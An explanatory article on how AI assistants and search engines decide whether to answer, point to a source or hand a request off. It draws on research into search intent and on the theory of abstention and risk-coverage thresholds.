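# Deciding when an AI assistant should answer, point to a source or hand off

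## The three choices and who makes them

A chatbot or search engine that can write its own replies can deal with a request in three ways. It can answer with text it has composed, defer to sources by sending the user to a page or document as the main response, or hand off the matter to a person, an organisation or another service that can act on it. Designers have to decide how the system chooses among these for each request, and evaluators have to judge whether it chose well. Both tasks relate to research on search intent, in which researchers try to establish what a person typing a query wants to do, and to the theory of selective prediction, which is about when a predictor should decline to predict because it is likely to be wrong.

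If someone asks how long *Casablanca* runs, the best reply is "102 minutes". A link to a film database would only add a click. Someone who types the name of a tax authority followed by "login" wants the login page, and even an accurate explanation of online tax accounts would delay them. Someone who writes that their chest has hurt for twenty minutes and their left arm feels numb needs an ambulance, so the assistant should give the emergency number and tell them to ring it now, before discussing what chest pain can mean.

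Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to answer, whatever it offers instead. Deferring, handing off and saying only "I don't know" all count. Asking a clarifying question only postpones the choice.

Replies usually combine these choices. When ChatGPT searches the web, it writes prose with links, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* describes a Sources button that opens a sidebar of references. This is still an answer, because the user can read it and stop. A link with a one-line summary ("file the form here, and have your reference number ready") is still a deferral, because the user has to open the page. An answer can also end with a referral. Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on some ordinary results pages. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), for many queries on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where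 Google considers information quality critical, these summaries include guidance on when to seek expert advice.

A rough way to sort most of these cases is to ask what happens if the user reads the reply and does nothing more. This test is less reliable for referrals. If a reply spends four paragraphs on the harmless causes of a symptom and one line on seeing a doctor, many readers will treat it as a plain answer, even if its designers meant it as a referral.

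### How the choice arose

Early web search involved almost no decision about how to respond. Engines returned a ranked list of links and users did the reading. AltaVista introduced short direct answers in 2002, according to Search Engine Watch's *Many MSN Direct Answers Now Online*, and by early 2005 Ask Jeeves and MSN had them too. The outlet already saw "a prelude to search engines becoming answer engines", at least for simple reference questions. Chilton and Teevan (2011), in *Addressing Information Needs Directly in the Search Result Page*, illustrated the change with a flight to Hyderabad. An older engine would direct the traveller to the airline, while a newer one showed the flight's status on the results page.

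*Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail* (Bernstein, Teevan and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that people had to write each type of answer by hand, so search engines offered these answers only for popular needs such as weather, definitions and films. The paper's own system, Tail Answers, tried to extend them to thousands of rarer needs.

In 2005, a search engine could answer a query directly only where somebody had built an answer, and it returned links for everything else. Language models removed that limit. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can use that ability to write a fluent reply to almost any request, so somebody has to work out when it shouldn't.

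Google has put such text in two places. AI Overviews appear on the ordinary results page and, by Google's own count, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*). AI Mode is a search page behind its own tab, where users can ask follow-up questions. It splits a request into many related searches and writes one response with supporting links (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). It is still by far the smaller product, with 6.8% of searches in October 2026 according to data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

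Chatbots developed in the opposite order, starting with only written answers, then gaining web search and later some ability to act. ChatGPT can now look for restaurant tables through OpenTable, Resy and Yelp. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the user finishes the booking in the chat or on the provider's side, depending on the provider, and that an OpenTable or Yelp booking that needs a credit card always goes to OpenTable. The user has to contact the provider to change or cancel a booking. Passing a booking to the provider is a literal hand-off, and a much more complete one than telling the user to phone.

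### What goes into a written answer

A language model can draw on what it learned in training or on pages that the system fetches when the request comes in (retrieval). Most chatbot replies don't use retrieval. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 6% of the ChatGPT exchanges involved a web search, and the proportion was lower on the other three, though it has been rising on all of them.

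A citation is a link that the system attaches to a statement as support, but the statement is grounded only if the page does support it. Amani and colleagues broke replies into single claims and compared each with the pages the system had found. Between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the platform and set-up, matched only pages the system had found but not cited. Upwards of 15% to 20% matched no page and probably came from training. On ChatGPT, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 3.47 for claims backed by the citation next to them. Links under a reply are therefore weak evidence for any one sentence in it. OpenAI tells users on its help page to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

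Confidence is an estimate of how likely a reply is to be right. It may be a number the system computes or a phrase in the reply such as "I'm fairly sure". Calibration is how closely those estimates match how often the replies are right. If a well-calibrated system attaches 80% confidence to a thousand replies, about 800 of them should be correct. Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful for choosing whether to answer, point to a source or hand off. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% for every reply is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that number to tell the safe replies from the risky ones.

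Some operators handle confidence through written instructions instead of a number. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), for example, instructs the model to say that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for a web address, figure, name or fact. If what it learned in training may be out of date, it should say so and direct the person to web search.

### Who decides

Deployed products spread the choice over several places, and it can be hard to tell from outside which of them produced a given reply.

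In one arrangement, a separate component decides whether the user sees an AI reply. Google uses this arrangement for AI Overviews, and described something similar for AI Mode when it launched the experiment in March 2025. If its systems found that a question was "better answered by links out to the web", the user would see links. But Google also said it was training the model to include a link when the user probably wanted to finish a task on a website, such as booking tickets. So even within AI Mode, the model made part of the choice and a separate component made the rest.

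Chatbots leave more to the model. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their APIs and counted how often each one searched the web. GPT-5.3-chat did so for 140 prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The counts don't describe ordinary traffic, because the researchers picked half of the prompts for having triggered a search in ChatGPT. They also measure a step before the choice between answering and deferring, since a model that searches and then writes up the results has still answered.

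Searching more did not reliably improve replies. On prompts where the model chose to search, GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 2.81 when the researchers switched it off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). An automated judge gave these scores, and in a check on 30 samples, its accuracy scores came within one point of the human rating only 67% of the time. The small Claude difference is therefore weak evidence, while the larger GPT difference is harder to dismiss.

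The operator, the company that runs the service, can influence these choices through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. To separate the effect of instructions from that of the model, Amani and colleagues gave each of three OpenAI models the web-search instructions of the other two, which outsiders had extracted and published. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts then led each model to search.

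| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

How often the assistant searched depended partly on its instructions, but more on the model. Under GPT-5.3-chat's rules, o4-mini searched about a quarter less often than under its own, yet still more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. An operator who copies a well-tested prompt to a new model can't assume that the new model will behave the same way.

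Instructions can be specific about the choice, though. The ones for GPT-5.3-chat tell the model to use the web when a query is just the short name of a site, such as "instagram", because the user is asking for a link to that site. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives more detailed instructions for questions about over-the-counter medicine for children. If the parent gives neither age nor weight, the model asks for both. If it can search, it looks up the product's label, checks it against an official copy, and reports the dose for that child. If it can't search or can't find the label, it gives no number from memory and points the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. If the label has no dose for a child of that age or weight, the model says so and refers the parent to a doctor or pharmacist. The same question can therefore lead to an answer,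 a deferral or a hand-off, depending mostly on what the system finds.

Anthropic publishes these passages, but the published text is probably incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a behaviour that its published prompt no longer mentioned. According to its reply, further blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, including guidelines on web search and citation. A model's description of its own instructions isn't proof, but if this one is accurate, some of the text that matters most for this choice is not public.

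Other people also influence the choice. In company and school workspaces, settings and role permissions determine whether ChatGPT can search at all, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. ChatGPT users can also start a search manually. Google users can't turn off AI Overviews, but according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, they can apply a Web filter after searching to see only text links.

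### When a correct answer is the worse choice

An answer can be correct and still serve the user worse than the page it came from. The system therefore needs to consider more than its chance of error when deciding whether to answer or step aside.

In the example of the Hyderabad flight, "on time" may be true when the assistant writes it, but the airline's page keeps updating and lets the user change the booking. A reply about the child's medicine can give the right dose but leave out the label's warning about other products with the same ingredient. A grader who checks each sentence against the facts would give both replies full marks. To see what the user lost, the grader has to compare each reply with what the user would have found, and could have done, at the source.

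A direct answer is sometimes more useful than the source page. A user who asks for a film's running time hasn't asked for anything else on the page, and many pages are long, badly organised or out of date. Google argues that AI Overviews give people the gist of a complicated topic faster, with links for anyone who wants more.

An operator can't settle the question by watching what users do next, either. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tracked the browsing of a consenting panel in the United States and Great Britain during February 2026. Of the sessions in which people used a standalone assistant such as ChatGPT, 34.1% included no visit to an outside website before, during or after, compared with 19.5% of the same people's sessions built around ordinary search. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company in the AI search business, and don't disclose the size of the panel.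 They do caution that staying inside the assistant doesn't necessarily mean the person got what they needed. A parent who read the right dose and closed the window would look the same in this data whether or not the missing warning applied to their child.

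## Working out what the user wants to do

Before a system can choose between an answer, a source and a hand-off, it needs some idea of what the user is trying to do. Most research on this starts from *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002). Broder argued that people often search the web for reasons other than a lack of information, which the older theory of information retrieval had assumed was the reason for searching. He sorted searches by three intents. In a navigational search, the user wants to reach a particular site, such as Greyhound's. In an informational search, they want to learn something that they expect to find on one or more pages. In a transactional search, they want to do something on a site, such as shop, download a file or look up an entry in a database.

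Broder estimated how common each intent was using a pop-up questionnaire that AltaVista showed to random users between June and November 2001. About one in ten responded, giving 3,190 usable returns, and 24.5% said they had a specific website in mind. He couldn't find a simple question to separate the other two intents, so he asked about online shopping and downloads, which gave a minimum for transactional searches. He then read 200 queries alongside the users' descriptions of what they were after. From these he estimated that about 36% of searches were transactional, leaving about 39% as informational.

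He also drew 1,000 queries at random from AltaVista's log, removed the non-English and sexual ones, and inspected the first 400 remaining. He classed 20% as navigational, 30% as transactional and 48% as informational, and didn't account for the other 2%. He had little faith in these figures because inferring intent from a query is "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

The survey and log shares differ partly because users classified their own searches in the survey, while a researcher classified those in the log. Someone who types a band's name to download a song can tick the download box in a survey, but a researcher reading the log sees only the band's name. Broder counted every query that didn't look navigational or transactional as informational, so cases like this probably inflated the informational share in the log. People who answer pop-up surveys are also an unusual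 sample. The gap between 36% and 30% transactional could easily be chance, since the shares are based on only 200 and 400 queries.

Rose and Levinson (2004) had more to go on, because they could also see which results AltaVista's users clicked and what they did next. Rose (2004), in *Why Is Web Search So Hard... to Evaluate?*, reprints their scheme. It keeps the navigational class whole and splits the informational one into:

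- closed questions with a single answer ("2004 election dates")
- open questions ("why are metals shiny")
- requests for anything at all about a topic ("color blindness")
- requests for advice ("help quitting smoking")
- attempts to find out where to get a product or service ("pella windows")
- requests for a list of sites to explore ("amsterdam universities")

Their "resource" class replaces Broder's transactional one. It covers downloading something, being entertained, using an online tool such as a unit converter, and obtaining something to use offline, such as a pumpkin-carving pattern.

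### Why the shares disagree

Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008), in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, used a program to classify more than 1.5 million queries by intent. It labelled over 80% informational and about 10% each navigational and transactional. When they coded 400 queries by hand, the program's labels matched theirs 74% of the time. They described the intent behind the rest as vague or mixed.

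The table compares these shares with others. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach, 2012) collects several of them, including figures from an earlier study by Lewandowski of three German search engines. The last row comes from a sample of searches on Microsoft's MSN, which Brenes, Gayo-Avello and Pérez-González and their helpers labelled by hand for *Survey and evaluation of query intent detection methods* (2009).

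| Study | Informational | Navigational | Transactional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broder, user survey | 39% (estimate) | 24.5% | 36% (estimate) |
| Broder, log | 48% | 20% | 30% |
| Rose and Levinson, log with clicks | 61–63% | 11–15% | 21–27% |
| Lewandowski (2006), German engines | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Jansen and colleagues, program | over 80% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Brenes and colleagues, hand labels | 63% | 27% | 10% |

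Some of the difference between Jansen's and Broder's results probably comes from the method. Jansen's program relied on the queries, not clicks, so it would tend to label a song title as informational even when the user wanted the file. Its errors could also explain most of the gap. If every wrong label were a navigational or transactional search that the program had called informational, the true informational share would be about 55%, but the real errors probably ran in several directions. Jansen and colleagues also complained that neither Broder nor Rose and Levinson had explained how they classified their queries, so nobody can check whether the categories have the same boundaries.

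Jansen and Spink (2007), in *The Effect on Click-through of Combining Sponsored and Non-sponsored Search Engine Results*, also found a split of roughly 80%, 10% and 10% in a day's searches on the search engine Dogpile. This isn't strong confirmation, because the 1.5 million queries in the other study also came from Dogpile, and both studies classified queries by features the researchers had chosen as typical of each intent. A designer should estimate the expected mix of requests from the product's own traffic rather than from any row of the table.

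### Clues in wording, clicks and context

Some queries make the user's intent fairly clear. A web address ending in ".com" suggests that the user wants a particular site, and "download" or "buy" suggests a transaction. Jansen's rules also counted a query as navigational if it named a company, organisation or person, or had fewer than three words.

Brenes and colleagues rebuilt those navigational rules and tried them on their 6,624 hand-labelled queries. The web-address rule was right 99.7% of the time but caught only 18% of the navigational queries. All the rules together caught 53%, but only 27% of the queries they flagged were navigational. Since 27% of the whole sample was navigational, flagging queries at random would have been right just as often. The rebuilt version may be unfair to the original, because one rule treats every short query with a name in it as a request for a website,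 and the list of 300,000 personal names included "john" and "jackson". A cleaner list would probably do better, but the rule would still be hard to trust.

Jansen's 74% also looks less impressive next to this sample, where a program that called every query informational would have been right 63% of the time.

Clicks are better evidence when there are enough of them. If nearly everyone who types a query clicks the same result, they probably wanted that site. One measure that Brenes and colleagues tested is the most popular result's share of all clicks for a query. Lewandowski and colleagues checked a similar idea on queries from the German portal T-Online, which two paid raters had judged. Among queries where the first result took at least 90% of the clicks, both raters had called 81% navigational. For fewer than 5%, neither rater had done so.

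About 41% of the queries in the MSN log had no click, and rare or new queries have little history to use. A missing click can also mean success. Rose gives the example of someone who searches "first woman in space", reads Valentina Tereshkova's name in a result's summary and leaves. Satisfied users leave without clicking more often as a system answers more queries itself.

Context is anything else the system knows when a query arrives, such as the user's earlier queries, their location, or the conversation so far. Someone who types "apple" just after "iphone battery draining" is probably looking for support. Clicks show what most people want from a query, but context can show that a particular user wants something else.

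All of these methods need a correct label to learn from or to score against, and that label is less reliable than it seems. Lewandowski and colleagues asked 549 T-Online users why they had just searched, then compared their answers with raters' labels for the same queries. Only 11% matched exactly. This was a strict test, since people could pick several labels and all of them had to match, but even on the navigational label alone, users and raters agreed only 45% of the time. The users' answers weren't reliable either. Some who typed a site's name or address said they had no specific site in mind. The researchers judged fewer than half the survey responses plausible, and they suspect that Broder's survey had the same problem.

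Lewandowski's team and Jansen's team both recommend giving each query a probability for each intent instead of a single label. This suits an assistant, which can then consider the less likely intents when it decides what to show.

### One word, several intentions

A user who types "apple" may want the company's home page, its shop, help with a phone, the share price, today's news or, occasionally, the fruit. The wording suggests a navigational search, since it is a single word and a company's name, and click history would probably support that reading. According to the Stanford NLP Group, someone who searches for Lufthansa expects the airline's home page as the first result. Most people who type "apple" presumably expect Apple's home page first too. A system with no other context should put the home page first and leave some room for the other readings.

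On December 4, 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* that searching for Apple in Google's AI Mode now brings up a card that looks like an ordinary first search result, with links to sections of Apple's site. Sometimes an AI-written reply follows, and sometimes the card appears alone. Rajan Patel, Google's vice-president of engineering for Search, told Schwartz that the intent was to show a response with further context below the card, "but perhaps that's not always the case". He offered to find out whether the missing replies were a bug or "just some non-determinism", meaning that the same query can produce different results at different times.

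So Google does mean to follow the card with a reply, and Patel was unsure why it sometimes doesn't. The design is reasonable, because people who want the site can click the card and people who want to know something about the company can read on. The card alone would serve the first group just as well, perhaps slightly better. In July 2025, when some AI Mode pages showed links and no reply, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode With Link Cards Only* assumed it was a bug. A page with only links can now be a good response to a company's name, even in a product built around written replies. Anyone evaluating AI Mode on such queries should run each one several times, because a single test might return links either with or without a reply.

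The system could also ask the user what they meant. A clarifying question costs every user some time, including those whose intent the system had guessed correctly. It is worth asking when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, L is what a wrong guess costs the user, and c is the cost of reading and answering the question. (The same kind of weighing gives the threshold for answering, in the next section.) Suppose that 30% of people who type "apple" want something other than the home page, that it takes them ten seconds to recover from the wrong response, and that a question takes five seconds to deal with. Guessing then costs three seconds on average and asking costs five, so the system should guess. Adding a useful reply under the card lowers L and makes the question even less worthwhile.

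The result changes when a mistake could be serious. For the parent asking about a child's medicine, a dose for the wrong weight could do real harm, so it is worth taking a few seconds to ask "How much does your child weigh?" However, the formula assumes that the user's reply settles the matter. A question is useless if every likely reply would lead to the same response, or if the user can't answer it. "Are you looking for information or a website?" is a poor question, given how badly T-Online's users classified their own searches.

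### From intent to response

A reasonable first guess is to answer informational requests, direct navigational ones to the site, and hand transactional ones to whoever can complete them. This rarely goes wrong for navigational requests if the system has identified the intent correctly.

Informational requests don't all call for the same kind of response. In Broder's survey, 15% of respondents preferred a page of links on their topic to the best single site. Someone looking for a list of Amsterdam universities, an example from Rose and Levinson, may also want to look around for themselves, and a summary could get in their way. A closed question calls for an answer, while a request for advice may call for an answer, a professional or both.

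Users still want the same things from transactional requests, but the best response has changed from a link to an answer because systems can do more. In 2004, Rose and Levinson classified "weather" and "measure converter" under resources because the user had to go to a site and use a tool there. Yahoo was already converting currencies at the top of its results page by then, and an assistant can now handle a weather or measurement request in one line.

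"Cancel my subscription" could call for any of the three responses. The user may need instructions because they can't find the cancel button, or they may know what to do and only want a link to the right page. They may also expect the assistant to cancel the subscription for them, which it can do only if it has access to the account. A link to the cancellation page with one line of instructions covers the first two readings, so the assistant doesn't need to ask which of them applies. It does need to know which subscription the user means, and if it can act on the account, it should confirm that the user wants it to before doing anything hard to undo. A text-based classifier that labelled the request "transactional" would resolve little of this uncertainty.

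### Requests in conversation

Broder's classes describe short search queries and fit chatbot prompts less well. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) examined samples of real chatbot conversations and settled on five classes: information seeking, content creation, coding, prompts not in English, and prompts with no clear request. They then trained classifiers and ran them on more than 1.8 million prompts, of which about 40% were information seeking.

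None of the five classes is navigational or transactional. Such requests may still have been present, since Ceron and colleagues wanted broad classes and were mainly interested in information seeking. The conversations also date from 2023 to 2025, when chatbots could do less on other websites. OpenAI's later instruction about users who type only "instagram" suggests that some people now use a chatbot to reach a site. Many requests, though, hardly raise the choice between answering, pointing to a source and handing off. If someone wants a cover letter or code, there is usually no existing page to send them to.

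Ceron and colleagues divide information-seeking prompts into factoid prompts, which a single verifiable source can answer, and analytical ones, which need comparison, instructions, prediction or judgement. "What is the capital of France?" is factoid, while a question about the pros and cons of living there is analytical. About 60% of the information-seeking prompts were analytical. These are harder to defer because the user may need several pages and help weighing them.

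Three models also handled analytical prompts less well than factoid ones. An automated judge checked whether replies that offered guidance included suitable disclaimers and referrals to professionals, and found that 21% of those replies fell short for analytical prompts, against 7% for factoid prompts. But factoid prompts can still be risky. In one example, the user asks whether someone allergic to one antibiotic can take another, and a wrong answer could put the user in hospital.

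In *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, Kilian and Elsweiler (2026) studied requests that people made to other people. They interviewed eight clerks at Munich Airport's information desks, who had more than 120 years of combined experience, and collected 720 requests from the clerks' accounts. They grouped the requests into 20 main classes by what the traveller needed to get on with a task. Some travellers needed to know the rules ("Am I allowed to bring my inhaler on the plane?"). Others wanted the status of a flight, step-by-step instructions or a recommendation.

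The classes are closer to the decision an assistant has to make than Broder's are. One clerk explained that a hungry traveller who asks where to eat wants the clerk to choose a few places that suit them, not to see the menu of every restaurant in the building. By the same reasoning, an assistant that replied with twenty restaurant links would have deferred at the wrong moment, even though each link might be useful. Travellers also often left out the question and said something like "I missed my flight", expecting to hear what to do next.

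People who asked "Where is the post office?" needed different answers depending on where they were. A caller planning a trip was usually content to hear that it was in the arrivals hall of Terminal 2, while someone standing at the counter needed directions. The clerks could tell which answer to give because they knew whether they were on the phone, and an assistant might use the location of the user's phone in the same way.

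Context also made the requests easier to classify. Kilian and Elsweiler gave an outside assessor 147 requests and the task behind each one. The assessor's labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This suggests that missing context caused some of the disagreement at T-Online, where the match was 11%. The two figures aren't comparable, though, because the T-Online raters were untrained, saw only the query and had to agree on several labels at once.

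The clerks recalled these requests in interviews in 2016 and 2017, so the set probably favours typical and memorable ones. Kilian and Elsweiler also left out requests for a service, such as a passenger's request that a clerk cancel a hotel reservation, so their classes don't cover "cancel my subscription" when the user expects the assistant to do the cancelling.

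## Setting the threshold for answering

Once a system has a reasonable guess at what the user wants, it has to decide whether its answer is good enough to give. The standard starting point is Chow's rule, from pattern recognition, the study of programs that sort inputs such as images into classes. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces the idea to papers C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

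### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong prediction costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and declining to predict costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. If the program is right with probability p, predicting costs 1 − p on average, while declining always costs c. The program should therefore predict when 1 − p is no more than c, or

p ≥ 1 − c

If the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for a wrong prediction, the program should predict only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. At exactly 80%, the expected penalty is the same for both choices. Lowering the penalty for declining raises this threshold.

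The program doesn't need to know p exactly, only which side of the threshold it falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because either is high enough for the program to predict.

Errors in p can still put it on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Mao describes a broader objection from Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who argued in 2016 that a threshold on confidence is generally not the best way to abstain unless the predictor is already the best possible one, and that designers should train a separate component to decide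 when to decline. Both objections concern the quality of p. A system that is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence will answer too often. The next section covers ways of estimating p.

### Adding the source and the hand-off

Chow's rule treats declining as a pure cost, but an assistant that declines can still help by deferring or handing off. The rule therefore needs four quantities:

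- p is the probability that the answer is right (in the last section, p was the chance of misreading the user's intent)
- a is the value of a right answer to the user
- L is the loss from a wrong answer
- v is the value of the better alternative, whether that is a source or a hand-off

The value v should already allow for the chance that the page doesn't help or that the expert is mistaken. On average, answering is worth p × a − (1 − p) × L. The system should answer when this is more than v, which rearranges to

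p > (v + L) / (a + L)

Chow's rule is the special case in which a right answer is worth 0, a wrong one loses 1, and the alternative is worth −c. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives an equivalent ratio based on the losses assigned to a correct result, an error and a rejection. In this section's notation, the ratio is (a − v) / (a + L), the largest chance of error at which answering is still worthwhile.

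The table works through three cases. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Request | a | L | v | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual fact | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Medical reference value | 1 | 9 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Navigational request | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 |

For a casual fact, such as a film's running time, a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. A link is worth somewhat less than a right answer because the user has to open it and find the answer. The system should answer if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

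For a medical reference value, such as the normal range for a blood test, the link is worth only slightly more than in the casual case, but a wrong answer does nine times as much harm. That greater harm makes the threshold much higher, so the system should answer only when the chance of error is at most 3%.

A user who types "instagram" gets the most value from a link to the site and very little from a paragraph about it. This puts the threshold for answering above 1. No probability can be that high, so the system should give the link even if it is certain that its paragraph would be entirely true.

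The classical theory doesn't cover this case. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) explains that the theory assumes an error is worse than a rejection and a rejection is worse than a correct classification. That is reasonable for a program that reads handwriting, since nobody would prefer an unread digit to a correctly read one. But people often prefer a link or a person to a correct answer from the assistant. For the user with chest pain and a numb arm, v is also greater than a, so the threshold is above 1.

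The user's intent therefore determines a and v, and the system's confidence affects only p. A better model would have a higher p and could answer more of the medical questions, but it would not handle "instagram" any better unless it also identified what the user wanted.

If the intent is uncertain, the system can average the values over the possible intents. Suppose a one-word query is either navigational or a request for a casual fact, with the values in the table. If there is a 90% chance that it is navigational, a averages 0.19 and v averages 0.96, so the system should give the link. Even an answer that is certain to be correct is worth more than the link only if that chance is below about 31%. This assumes that the system must choose between the two. A page that shows both, as Google's AI Mode does for Apple, can serve both kinds of user.

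The theory doesn't require a single threshold for the whole product. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of declining vary with each input, and Chow's rule keeps the same form. Mao treats abstention as a special case of deferral, with one expert and a constant cost. The general version has several experts, each with its own cost, which may depend on the request. An assistant choosing between a web page, a pharmacist and a booking service has roughly this problem.

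An operator can also use the formula in reverse to find out what an existing threshold assumes. Suppose an operator requires 90% confidence for everything. With a at 1 and v at 0.6, this threshold is right only if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. With v at 0.7, as in the medical case, it is right only if the harm is twice the good. Few people would accept so low a ratio for a medical reference value if they saw it stated.

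### Risk and coverage

A threshold applies to one request at a time, but an operator also needs to know how it affects the whole service. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines two measures for this. Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers itself. Selective risk is the average loss on those requests, which is the error rate if every error counts the same. Each measure is of little use without the other, because a system could reach zero selective risk by answering almost nothing.

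The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. To draw it, an evaluator ranks a set of questions from the most to the least confident answer, then works down the list, calculating the error rate so far at each question. Here are ten invented questions.

| Rank | Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
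| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.82 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.62 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

If these are casual facts, the threshold of 0.80 lets the system answer the top seven questions, and it gets one wrong. If they are medical questions, the threshold of 0.97 lets it answer only the top two. The risk jumps to 20% at the fifth question, then falls because the next two answers are right.

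A threshold of 0.80 applies to the least certain question the system answers, while a 20% limit on selective risk applies to the average across all the questions it answers. An operator who set only a 25% limit on selective risk could answer nine of these questions, including those with confidence of 0.71 and 0.62. By the formula, answering those two is worth 0.42 and 0.24, while a link would have been worth 0.6 each time. The limit allows these two poor decisions because the easier questions lower the average risk.

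Operators often set a limit on risk because it is hard to put a number on the loss from declining a request. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that this is especially hard when losses from errors and rejections are in different units, such as harm to a patient and minutes of a doctor's time. An operator can cap the selective risk and answer as many requests as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. A minimum coverage makes sense if, say, the staff behind a hand-off can take only a fifth of all requests. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as setting a loss for declining. In all three, the assistant answers the requests with the lowest expected loss and stops at some cut-off. The approaches differ in the cut-off and in the number the operator has to supply.

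This result assumes that declining is equally bad for every request, which isn't true for an assistant that gets many kinds of requests. If film facts, blood tests and company names share one curve, a confident paragraph about Instagram would rank near the top, even if the user only wanted a link to the site. It makes more sense to remove the requests where the user would prefer a link or a person, then draw a separate curve for each remaining kind.

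El-Yaniv and Wiener also examined whether a system could guarantee no errors. They found that a classifier that separates classes with a straight line or flat plane can, in some cases, give that guarantee only by rejecting every input, even when the data contain no noise. Language models are very different from these classifiers, but an operator who promises that an assistant will never be wrong should expect it to answer few questions.

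### Choosing a cut-off from test questions

In the ten-question table, the first four answers are all correct, but that is weak evidence for setting the threshold after the fourth question. A system with a true error rate of 47% would get all four right about 8% of the time.

Designers can allow for this kind of luck by using a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that they keep aside for choosing the cut-off. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version that works as follows:

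1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, such as 10%, and the acceptable chance of missing that target, such as 5%.
2. List the possible cut-offs before looking at any results.
3. Run the system on the calibration set. For each answer, record its uncertainty score and whether it was wrong.
4. For each cut-off, count the answers that the system would have given (n) and how many of them were wrong (k).
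5. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, which is higher than k/n to allow for luck.
6. Choose the cut-off that lets the system answer most often while keeping the upper bound within the target. If none does, report that the target is out of reach.

The score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as wrong answers tend to be scored as more uncertain than right ones. This avoids some of the problems with p, but the resulting cut-off meets a chosen risk limit and may not be the one that serves users best.

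Dong and Shinnou consider two ways of calculating the upper bound. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin to the observed error rate:

k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

where γ is the chance that the bound turns out too low. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which there would be only a γ chance of seeing k errors or fewer. Suppose the system answers 400 calibration questions and gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 5%. With γ at 5%, the Hoeffding bound is 11.1% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 7.2%. With a 10% target, the same cut-off would fail under Hoeffding and pass under Clopper–Pearson.

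Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the designer divides the allowed chance of failure, γ, among them. With 20 possible cut-offs, γ falls from 5% to 0.25% for each, and the Clopper–Pearson bound in the example rises to about 9%, which is still low enough to pass.

Strict targets need a lot of data. Even if the system makes no errors and the designer tests only one cut-off, it takes 29 answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, 99 to show that it is below 3%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. A team with 50 labelled medical questions can't show that the error rate is below 3%, however good the system is.

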